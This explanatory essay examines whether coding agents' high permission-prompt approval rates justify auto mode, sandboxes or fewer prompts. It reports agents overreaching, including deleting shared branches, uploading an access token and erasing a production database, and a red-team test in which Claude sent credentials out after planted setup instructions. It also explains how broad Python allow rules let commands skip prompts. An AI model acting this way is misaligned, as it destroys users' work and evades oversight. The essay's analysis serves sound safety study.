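# High approval rates as an argument for removing agent permission prompts

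## Permission prompts and the argument from approval rates

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so most agents can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or deny an action before it runs. The approval rate is the share of these prompts that users approve. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, put this rate at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, and used the figures to argue that its agent should show far fewer prompts. Other companies make much the same argument without giving a figure.

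### One prompt and its answers

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, some stored on the developer's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server and writes a command to delete those whose names match a pattern. In Manual mode, Claude Code then shows the developer the command and waits for an answer before running it.

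If the developer answers yes, the command runs once. Answering yes with "don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets later commands of the same kind run without a prompt. In recent versions, the prompt can also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". According to Anthropic's documentation, this option approves the command and moves the whole session to a mode where a second model does the reviewing. If the developer answers no, the command doesn't run, and the developer can tell the agent what to do instead. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

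The branch example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of incidents. The developer may have meant only the local branches, and colleagues may need the ones on the server. That makes the prompt a dangerous request, meaning one for an action that would do serious harm or that the user would refuse if they understood it. The agent has gone beyond what the user asked, with no attacker involved. This is overreach, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour.

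Agents act often enough that nobody could answer a prompt for everything. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a week of sampled traffic from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The median session contained 13 tool calls, and one session in ten contained more than 111. Some of those calls only read or search files, which Claude Code, for one, does without asking. For the rest, products have four main ways to let an action run without a prompt:

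- An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run. It can be as narrow as a single test command or broad enough to cover any program written in Python.
- A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Codex works freely inside its sandbox by default and asks only when an action would cross the edge.
- In bypass mode the agent acts with no permission prompts and no reviewer. Claude Code's switch for it bears the name "dangerously skip permissions", while GitHub (2026) offers Copilot users a level called Bypass Approvals.
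- An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version is auto mode; Codex and Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, both have one called Auto-review.

### The published figures

The 93% figure appears in Anthropic's March account of how it built auto mode, which compared the options Claude Code users had at the time. Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but laborious to maintain, and bypass mode as offering no protection. Manual prompts were in between, and "in practice users accept 93% of them anyway". Anthropic linked this to approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive to prompts as they answer more of them.

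The 97% figure dates from 7 August 2026 and also concerns Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that "users approve 97% of permission prompts". The company granted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that so high a rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". The hedge "suggests" is warranted, though people tend to omit it when they repeat the figure.

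Neither announcement gives the number of users or prompts behind its rate, or the period it covers. Taken at face value, the rates imply that refusals fell from 7% to 3% between March and August, though the people still seeing prompts in August may differ from those who saw them in March. Outside coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), attributes the 97% to Anthropic and adds no independent count.

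*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 99.1% approval rate for Codex's automated reviewer on OpenAI's internal traffic. This is not a third measurement of how often users approve actions, though it is easy to mistake for one. The paper illustrates the rate with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, a person would have faced all 720. The paper also asserts that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, but it gives no user approval rate with that claim.

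Cursor's case is similar. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they don't report how many people do. They report only how the software behaves. The reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions that reach it, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode include at least one interruption. In a support thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, someone who had worked on the feature's design defended it as safer for most of the people who "simply click Run on every command", but also didn't say how many people do this.

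No user approval rate appears to be public for OpenAI, Cursor or Microsoft. Microsoft has released a great deal of data on agents, but the fields that Liu and colleagues list for their 775 million tool calls cover timing, tool names and whether a call succeeded, not how a user answered a prompt. It is less certain whether Google has published a rate. A complaint on its developer forum, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, concerns a setting for running commands without approval and contains no figure. So the argument rests largely on two numbers from one company about one product.

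### What Anthropic did with them

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to switch on. Until then, the default had required approval for every file write and shell command. The preview went to Team plans first and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, needed an administrator's consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mostly compares auto mode with bypass mode, saying that it let people run long tasks with less risk than skipping permissions altogether. For a user who reviews every action carefully, Anthropic wrote, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

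By August, Anthropic was instead comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts", and concluded that auto mode was at least as safe. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the change that day. To justify it, Anthropic cited the approval rate along with users' own settings, simulated attacks, a review of real sessions and a controlled test against human reviewers. Auto mode remained optional on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud providers that resell Claude, but Anthropic planned to make it the default there the following month.

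In an update on 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. By late November the change was nearly complete in Claude Code. Anthropic listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs with no mode set, and administrators can turn auto mode off. In Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, Anthropic was still rolling the default out to Team plans, and most new tasks on Enterprise plans still began in "Manually approve".

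Anthropic was not alone in moving the default. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor starts new users in Auto-review.

### The argument in steps

None of the vendors sets the argument out formally. Put together from their statements, it runs like this:

1. Users approve nearly every permission prompt. (Observed, in Claude Code.)
2. So they are mostly not reviewing what they approve. (Inferred.)
3. So the prompts protect them very little. (Inferred.)
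4. Meanwhile the prompts cost time and attention. (Partly observed.)
5. So vendors should remove the prompts or hand them to another reviewer. (A recommendation.)

The largest jump is from step 1 to step 2. An approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, because a user who studies each one and finds nearly all of them harmless will have much the same rate as a user who approves without looking. To tell the two apart, one would want to know the share of all prompts that are dangerous requests (the base rate), which neither of Anthropic's announcements gives. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which gives Anthropic's reading some support.

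Step 3 concerns a different quantity, the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer stops. The miss rate is the share that gets through. If users approve 97 of every 100 prompts, the three they reject might include all of the dangerous requests or none of them. A direct test can determine which is true, but an approval rate can't.

Step 3 can also happen without step 2. Trębacz and colleagues list both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve what they shouldn't, and someone who reads a command closely but can't tell what it does will still approve it. Showing fewer prompts might cure fatigue, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't understand the command.

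Step 4 is partly about how often an agent stops, which is easy to log. OpenAI's illustration of 720 stops against three gives an idea of the scale. The effect on attention is harder to observe, but the vendors rely on it more, because they say each needless prompt makes the next one less likely to be reviewed properly. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, adds that the problem grows when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between their prompts. If this account is right, step 4 also partly explains step 2.

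### Three different conclusions

Step 5 combines proposals that need different evidence. Vendors encourage this with their wording. Anthropic, for example, documents auto mode under the heading "Eliminate permission prompts with auto mode", although the feature mainly changes who reviews actions.

One proposal is to remove the prompts without replacing them, which amounts to bypass mode for everyone. That would make sense if the prompts stopped almost nothing, or if a sandbox already contained any damage an agent could do. A high approval rate doesn't establish either condition, since even an inattentive reviewer might stop one dangerous request in ten. Anthropic calls bypass mode "unsafe in most situations" and hasn't recommended otherwise despite the 97% approval rate.

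Another option is to replace the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox boundary and the requests that arise there stay the same, but a model answers them instead of the user. Justifying the swap requires the catch rates of both the model and the user on the same requests. It also requires the model's false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that it stops, because frequent false alarms would bring the interruptions back. The approval rate may suggest that users are weak reviewers, but it contains no information about the model. Users also keep some role after the swap. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex ends its current turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews.

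The mildest proposal is to ask less often and keep the user as the reviewer of whatever remains. Sandboxes and narrow allow rules both do this. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI gives similar advice even to users of its automated reviewer, telling them to "fix the boundary first" if too many mundane actions need review. Judging this proposal requires knowing whether the actions that no longer trigger prompts are harmless. Separate approval rates for each kind of action would help with that more than a single rate across all prompts, which combines routine package downloads with the deletion of a colleague's branch.

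Real products can reduce permission prompts and add a new reviewer at the same time. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, calls that can be sandboxed run in the sandbox, and all others go to a reviewing model, which can allow the call, try another approach or ask the user. If accidents become rarer after someone turns this mode on, you can't tell from the drop alone whether the reduced prompting or the new reviewer caused it.

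## The case for removing prompts that users nearly always approve

People who want fewer prompts argue that a permission prompt protects users only if they read it, and that most users of a coding agent soon stop reading. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company first relied on prompts in Claude Code because its users were developers who could judge such requests, but approval fatigue "showed up within weeks". The blogger thezvi similarly wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been "just clicking yes to requests mostly without thinking, which isn't safe either".

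On this view, a new default should be compared with how an average user handles prompts, not how a careful one does. If the average user reviews almost nothing, removing a prompt barely reduces safety, and it may leave the user more attention for the remaining prompts.

### Plans and prompts

Anthropic's best evidence that people have stopped reading permission prompts is that Claude Code users reject only 3% of them, but reject 39% of the plans the agent can present before it starts work. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, argues that this contrast gives the 97% approval rate its meaning. The contrast does rule out one innocent explanation, that users approve nearly every prompt because Claude's work is so good, since they clearly find plenty to object to in its plans.

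But users may reject plans for different reasons than they reject commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the dialog that appears when a plan is ready. The only way to refuse is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change, so rejecting a plan amounts to asking for another draft. A user might do that because the plan picks the wrong library or leaves out the tests, but neither is a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. If users eventually approve every plan, a 39% rejection rate means about 0.64 rejections per approved plan, which looks like ordinary drafting, with an average of less than one round of revision.

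Someone who has spent ten minutes correcting a plan has dealt with most of their objections before the first command appears. They can then approve the commands quickly because they have agreed to the plan behind them. In that case, the low refusal rate would partly result from careful review done earlier.

Anthropic gives both rates for "users" in general, so it's also unclear how far the two describe the same people. Users can switch on plan mode themselves, and those who do may like checking things more than most.

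Response times would be more useful evidence than the contrast. Vonk writes that people often approve so fast that they seem to be clicking through, but Anthropic's announcement contains no timings. If users typically answered prompts for long, unfamiliar commands in under a second, it would be hard to argue that they were reading them. The 39% figure makes reflexive approval more plausible but doesn't measure it, so Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each faced a planted dangerous command, matters more to the dispute.

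### What users do to their own settings

Users' settings are harder to dismiss as evidence, because they record what people did to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash, the tool Claude Code uses to run shell commands, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

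Many of the allow rules are much broader than they look. For example, `Bash(python:*)` covers every command that begins with "python". A user might add this rule to avoid being asked each time the agent runs a script, but it also allows commands that contain a whole Python program on the same line. That program can delete a directory, send a file of passwords to a web address, or run any other shell command.

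Suppose the agent decides to delete an old folder that is in its way. If it uses the shell's delete command, Claude Code in Manual mode may well stop and ask. If it uses a line of Python instead, the rule matches and the folder is deleted without a prompt. The agent needn't be trying to evade anything, since Python is often just more convenient. The same goes for Node, which runs JavaScript. Anthropic also puts package managers' "run" commands in this group. These execute scripts defined in a project's files, which an agent may be able to edit.

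According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules like the Python one. It isn't entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, which seems more likely, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are percentages of rule writers, about a quarter of active users wrote such a rule.

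Auto mode sets these broad rules aside while it is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach its classifier, the model that reviews actions. So a user with a Python rule who switches from Manual mode to auto mode gets more review of Python commands, even though auto mode prompts less often. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to set aside will always be incomplete.

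The other two figures are harder to interpret. The 62% counts anyone who has ever turned off all review or clicked "don't ask again", even if only for a single harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a person who opens twenty sessions a day counts ten times as much as one who opens two. Some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where bypass mode is a reasonable choice.

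### When the alternative is no review

These statistics support an argument for milder defaults that holds whether or not people read prompts. If a strict default annoys enough users into switching it off, a milder default could stop more dangerous requests overall, even if it is worse for the people who would have kept the strict one.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a quarter of users respond to constant prompts by turning off all review, and so stop no dangerous requests, while the rest keep the prompts and stop 60%. If every user faces the same number of dangerous requests, the strict default stops 45% of them overall. An automated reviewer that stops 50% and that everyone leaves on would stop more in total, even though it catches a smaller share than the users who do review.

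There is decent anecdotal evidence that permission prompts push people to look for ways around them. Anthropic reports that fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll software company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. For *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had started building his own replacement for the prompts. His prototype sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to let them skip the prompts altogether.

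Not every user who dislikes the prompts would turn them off, though. A researcher writing as gjiang-economics complained about them but wasn't comfortable bypassing them around research data and git operations.

A bigger difficulty is that changing the default doesn't automatically switch people who had already turned prompts off. According to Anthropic's documentation, a terminal session takes its mode from a launch flag first, then from the user's settings, and uses the built-in default only if neither specifies a mode. So someone who starts Claude Code with the bypass flag still gets bypass mode. Someone who saved bypass mode as their personal default may be asked once whether to switch to auto mode, and can decline.

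The change automatically moves people who never chose a mode, including, as Vonk points out, everyone who never thought about it. Without the change, most of them would have started in Manual mode, with whatever allow rules they had accumulated. For them, the "no review" argument has to rest on a prediction that some would eventually have switched to bypass mode and that auto mode may keep them from doing so. If the argument is right, the share of sessions starting in bypass mode should have fallen since August, but Anthropic's published figure of 25% predates the change, so it can't show whether this happened.

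### From approving to interrupting

The behavior of experienced users is another reason to think that oversight can survive without prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and includes data on people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

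Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It also warns against rules requiring people to approve every action, which it expects to create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* also takes the study as evidence against the oversimplified claim that nobody reviews anything.

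The reading is plausible, but the study is thin support for replacing prompts. One problem is size. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the interruption rate as ticking up slightly, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns alone. Another is that interruptions often have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause:

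| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The list isn't exhaustive, and some of the corrections may have prevented real damage, but most of the items are steering, much like sending back a plan. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each step.

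Interrupting an agent also works badly against fast mistakes. The developer who asked the agent to clean up old branches would have had perhaps a second to stop the deletion once it began, whereas a permission prompt would have appeared beforehand. Watching works better when an agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program.

Defenders of fewer prompts can reply that most mistakes are repairable. In a sample of nearly a million actions from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If Claude Code's actions are similar, only a small share of them would need approval in advance. But Claude made those ratings itself, and the sample covers many kinds of agent besides Claude Code. Irreversible actions can also account for most of the serious harm even if they are rare.

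Anthropic later acknowledged that supervising agents by interrupting them "too is fallible". The user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent drifting, which gets harder when agents write longer commands or people run several agents at once. The Nuro engineer in Vorwerck's article usually keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when he needs to, so he has little chance of catching a bad command as it runs.

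The experienced users' choice to give up the prompts does not by itself justify removing them for everyone. Those users had hundreds of sessions to learn how Claude goes wrong, whereas a default would also remove the prompts for people on their first day. The study also found that Claude often stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so a new user in auto mode loses some of these questions as well as the permission prompts.

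### The cost of asking

Answering a prompt takes a moment, but the agent may wait much longer for the answer. gjiang-economics describes starting a long task, walking away, and returning ten minutes later to find Claude Code stopped at the first unfamiliar command. Running two sessions doubles the problem. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it likewise complained that its old default kept users from starting a large task and leaving it.

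The harm from permission prompts is clearest when agents work overnight. The Nuro engineer Vorwerck describes started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review). A permission prompt at 10:05 could have stopped the agent until he returned, and he would have lost the whole night's work. Vorwerck reports that across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

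Anthropic's main productivity figure is weaker evidence. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests), but it didn't describe the comparison group or any adjustment for differences between the groups. Auto mode was optional at the time, so these users or their employers had chosen to turn it on. They may already have been heavier users, or have had work that suited long unattended runs. Anthropic doesn't report a randomised trial, which would separate these explanations from an effect of auto mode itself. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software, since a colleague still has to review each one and may reject it.

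The engineers Vorwerck interviewed still check some of Claude's work. The one at Nuro reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. One at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic picked these customers, so their habits don't show how users in general behave, but they fit a policy of asking about a few consequential actions better than a policy of never asking.

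Sandboxing reduces prompts without requiring anyone to judge each of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Haugland reports 40% fewer stops for Cursor, but the two figures come from different products and probably count different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better.

An 84% cut in prompts could make the remaining ones much more informative. If two of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from 0.2% to 1.25%, and the user has far fewer prompts to read. This works only if the removed prompts were harmless. Claude Code's sandbox permits writes inside the user's working folder, so an agent can still destroy unsaved work there without asking.

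Sandboxes also help where reviewers of any kind may fail. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with malicious instructions. They looked like routine setup steps but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case, because the instructions came from the user and a classifier would detect nothing unusual in Claude following them. This is a good argument for adding a sandbox, but a much weaker one for removing prompts from users who don't have one.

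### Who gains from longer runs

Vendors have a commercial interest in removing prompts. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours, and customers who pay by usage pay more when the agent does more. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the company also sees auto mode as enabling another product, Claude Tag. The incentive is less direct with flat-fee subscribers. According to thezvi, Anthropic loses money on people who use its $200 plan to the limit, and it has stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that auto mode's classifier needs.

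The approval rates, settings figures and interruption rates all come from Anthropic, which wants to show fewer prompts. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want outside checks. Those are hard to do because, as Latent Space notes, Anthropic's access to Claude Code's usage data gives it measures of autonomy that nobody else has.

The usual reply is that vendors suffer from accidents too. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff, so a bad reviewing model would endanger its own systems. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's logged incidents include an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and another attempting changes to a production database. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped Claude when it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which the cluster runs its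 software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

That gives Anthropic a reason to want auto mode to work, but its customers can have more at stake in an accident. If an agent deletes a small company's only copy of a database, the company loses its data, while Anthropic may lose a customer. The Gusto engineer who checks production changes by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

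## The case for keeping them: rare harm, deterrence and responsibility

The Gusto engineer who checks production changes by hand is following Anthropic's advice. Anthropic argues for fewer prompts, but in the post that made auto mode the default, it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

People who want to keep more of the prompts can accept that users approve 97% of them, and even that much of this is careless clicking. They can still argue that a high approval rate is to be expected because serious accidents are rare, that agents and users behave better when agents have to ask permission, and that people should make the decisions about their own files.

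### Paying for a rare event

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so most permission prompts should end in approval. A high approval rate doesn't show that the prompts are useless, just as thirty years without a fire don't show that fire insurance was a waste of money. Users put up with the routine prompts so that they can stop the agent when it is about to delete a production database.

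Even a 3% refusal rate adds up. Anthropic says that prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions every day. At a hundred prompts a day, a developer who refuses 3% would refuse about fifteen in a working week. If only one refusal in a hundred stopped something dangerous, that developer would avoid an accident about once every seven weeks. The real share could be much lower, because Anthropic doesn't describe the refused requests and some users probably just changed their minds.

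*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two accidents of the kind this argument is about. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent running in Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, and the backup stored beside it, without asking anyone to confirm. Even a modest chance of stopping a command that destructive could justify many permission prompts.

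Prompts are less reliable than fire insurance because they only work if the user notices what is wrong, whereas a homeowner is covered even if they weren't paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused the planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If approval fatigue is real, each additional prompt also makes users less likely to catch a dangerous command. Resilient Cyber goes further and concludes that human review has become "a formality".

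Permission prompts that stop only one harmful action in seven could still be worth the interruptions if the potential loss is large and no better safeguard is available, but one often is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the Replit deletion to a sandbox setting so broad that it let the agent write to production during a development task. A narrower setting would have stopped the deletion whether or not anyone was reading prompts.

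People who distrust automated reviewers often prefer sandboxes to prompts. Willison, for example, pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. But according to Resilient Cyber, he wants the operating system to restrict an agent's access to files and the network, since those limits behave the same way every time. The insurance argument is therefore strongest where a sandbox can't help because the agent needs dangerous access to do its job, such as when it has to change a production database.

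### The Windows programs that stopped asking

An approval rate covers only the requests that were made. If having to ask a person deters dangerous requests, most of the remaining requests will be acceptable, and users will rightly approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate might then be a sign that the prompts are working.

This could happen in three ways. Developers could design software to avoid triggering prompts, the agent could choose different commands when a person has to approve them, or users could give it safer tasks. The best evidence is for the first and comes from Windows.

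With Windows Vista, Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC), which required the user's approval before a program could make a system-level change such as turning off the firewall. About 75% of machines outside large organisations had a single account with full administrator rights, and many programs were written on the assumption that they could change anything. UAC gave administrators two security tokens at login. Programs ran with the weaker one, and Windows used the stronger one only after the user approved a prompt.

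Fathi, who ran core operating system development at Microsoft, reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that home administrators who shared their data approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. He worried that people were "responding out of habit", and Anthropic wrote much the same about Claude Code eighteen years later.

But the post also reported that the number of different programs triggering prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Many software makers had updated their programs to stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need. A separate Microsoft article, also titled *User Account Control*, explains that the company introduced the feature partly to help developers write programs that run without administrator rights. OSNews'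 *Rethinking User Account Control* took the figures as proof that UAC "is really working".

Part of the fall in sessions with prompts probably had another cause. Fathi expected people to install less software and change fewer settings as their machines got older, which would reduce prompts even if no developer changed anything. This may also have lowered the count of programs. Still, he credits updated software with much of the change, and so many developers probably wouldn't have updated their programs if the prompts hadn't annoyed their customers.

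The case is useful because the approval rate rose by two points over the same period. Anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the prompts were achieving very little and missed their effect on the software industry.

Prompts for coding agents probably don't have the same effect. A Vista prompt concerned a particular program, and if customers complained, its maker could fix the program once for all of them. A coding agent writes new commands for each task. Complaints about its prompts go to the company that makes both the agent and the prompts, and that company can respond most easily by prompting less.

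Windows components caused about 40% of UAC prompts, and Microsoft's default setting for Windows 7 stopped prompting when users changed Windows settings. It still prompted when other companies' programs tried to change the system, which kept pressure on outside developers to avoid triggering prompts. The nearest equivalent today would be pressure on companies that make tools for agents. A database company, for instance, might offer a read-only tool that customers could safely let agents use without a prompt.

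A Vista program that never triggered a prompt had to run with the weaker token, so it lacked the power to change the system. An agent can avoid a prompt and still have that power, for instance by using Python when the user has a broad allow rule for it. A fall in the number of prompts would then be weak evidence of a fall in the number of dangerous actions.

### The surveillance court's 99%

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a secretive court that rules on government applications to carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. In 2013, critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of them, much the same criticism that Claude Code's users face.

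Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, responded in letters to members of Congress, arguing that the 99% counts only final applications, which have already been through most of the scrutiny. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. After the judge indicates which way they are leaning, the government can amend the application, request a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it.

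The court had only just started counting how often its questions or actions led to substantive changes. Between July and September 2013, they did so in 24.4% of the matters submitted, not counting corrections of typing errors.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. Walton conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". Steve Vladeck, a law professor quoted by CIO, called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was objecting to. A call from the court's lawyer could lead the government to spy on fewer people, or just to write a better application. Connecticut Public (2013) remarked that the letter also exposed the court to the charge of working "hand in glove" with the government's lawyers.

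The approval rate was not unusual either. Lawfare pointed to a footnote in Walton's letter comparing it with ordinary wiretap cases, in which courts refused only five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. Lawfare wrote that the surveillance court "looks tough" by comparison. It also wanted to know how often federal and state judges modify applications for search-and-seizure warrants before granting them, since that would help to show how strict the surveillance court is.

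Even so, Walton is right on the basic point that a reviewer can approve nearly everything at the last step and still have changed a good deal before it. This does little to defend permission prompts, though, because the two approval rates count different things. If a user refuses a command and Claude comes back with a better one, Anthropic's figures include both the refusal and the approval, whereas the court's statistics left out rejected first versions.

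Claude's plans resemble the government's drafts more closely, since users who send a plan back for changes may do most of their reviewing at that stage. But that is at least as good a reason to have users review plans as it is to prompt them for each command.

Unlike a developer in the middle of a task, the court also has a week for review, a legal staff, and records of earlier decisions to consult when the government seeks a renewal. The same government lawyers return week after week, so they can learn what the judges will accept. A coding agent usually presents a finished command and waits for a yes or no. Unless someone has saved an instruction, it may start the next session with no record of what the user refused.

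The 24.4% also measures only correction and leaves out deterrence. Walton's figures don't include any requests the government decided not to make because it expected the court to refuse. Approval rates for agent permission prompts would likewise omit commands that an agent never proposed.

### Would an agent choose differently?

A prompt can deter an agent only if the agent takes into account that a person will see the command. It could do so without anything like a fear of being caught, because its instructions can describe the permission mode, and any refusal by the user stays for a while in the text the model works from.

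Agents respond to being told their limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent overreached in 3.9% of runs with this statement and 15.8% without it. With GLM-4.6, the figures were 0% and 17.1%. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Telling an agent that someone will check its commands might also change what it attempts, but the experiment didn't test this.

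The same researchers also have the nearest thing to direct evidence on deterrence. They ran four agents on 500 ordinary tasks that offered chances to overreach. In one task, the agent had to tidy a folder that held, among the rubbish, the only copy of some production credentials. OpenHands, an open-source agent that the researchers describe as asking before it continues, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. For Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. The difference was largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

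Asking may not be the reason, because these products differ in their instructions, their tools and much else. The benchmark also disables the permission gate, so it doesn't measure how agents behave when a person is waiting to approve each command.

A second study by the same seven researchers, from the same month, casts further doubt on the result. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenHands overreached most, at an average rate of 36%, compared with 11% to 16% for the other three agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overreached in 42.8% of runs.

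The two studies counted different things. *SNARE* treated any unrequested addition or deletion of a file as overreach, even if the user might not have minded. It also favored the kinds of task that had already produced overreach, and added small nudges to the tasks. *SNARE* warns that its rates show how often overreach could be provoked, not how often it occurs in normal use. These choices help explain why the rates went up, but it's less clear why OpenHands went from best to worst, though perhaps it leaves more stray files behind. A ranking that reverses when the method changes is weak support for deterrence.

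If permission prompts deter agents, an agent should propose fewer risky commands when prompts are on, and a vendor could test this. The vendor would run one agent on one set of tasks, switch prompts on for a random half of the runs, and count the risky commands proposed per thousand actions, whether or not they were allowed to run. The people who label commands as risky shouldn't know which runs had prompts. If the agent proposes five risky commands per thousand actions without prompts and three with them, the prompts have prevented two, even if users approve everything they see.

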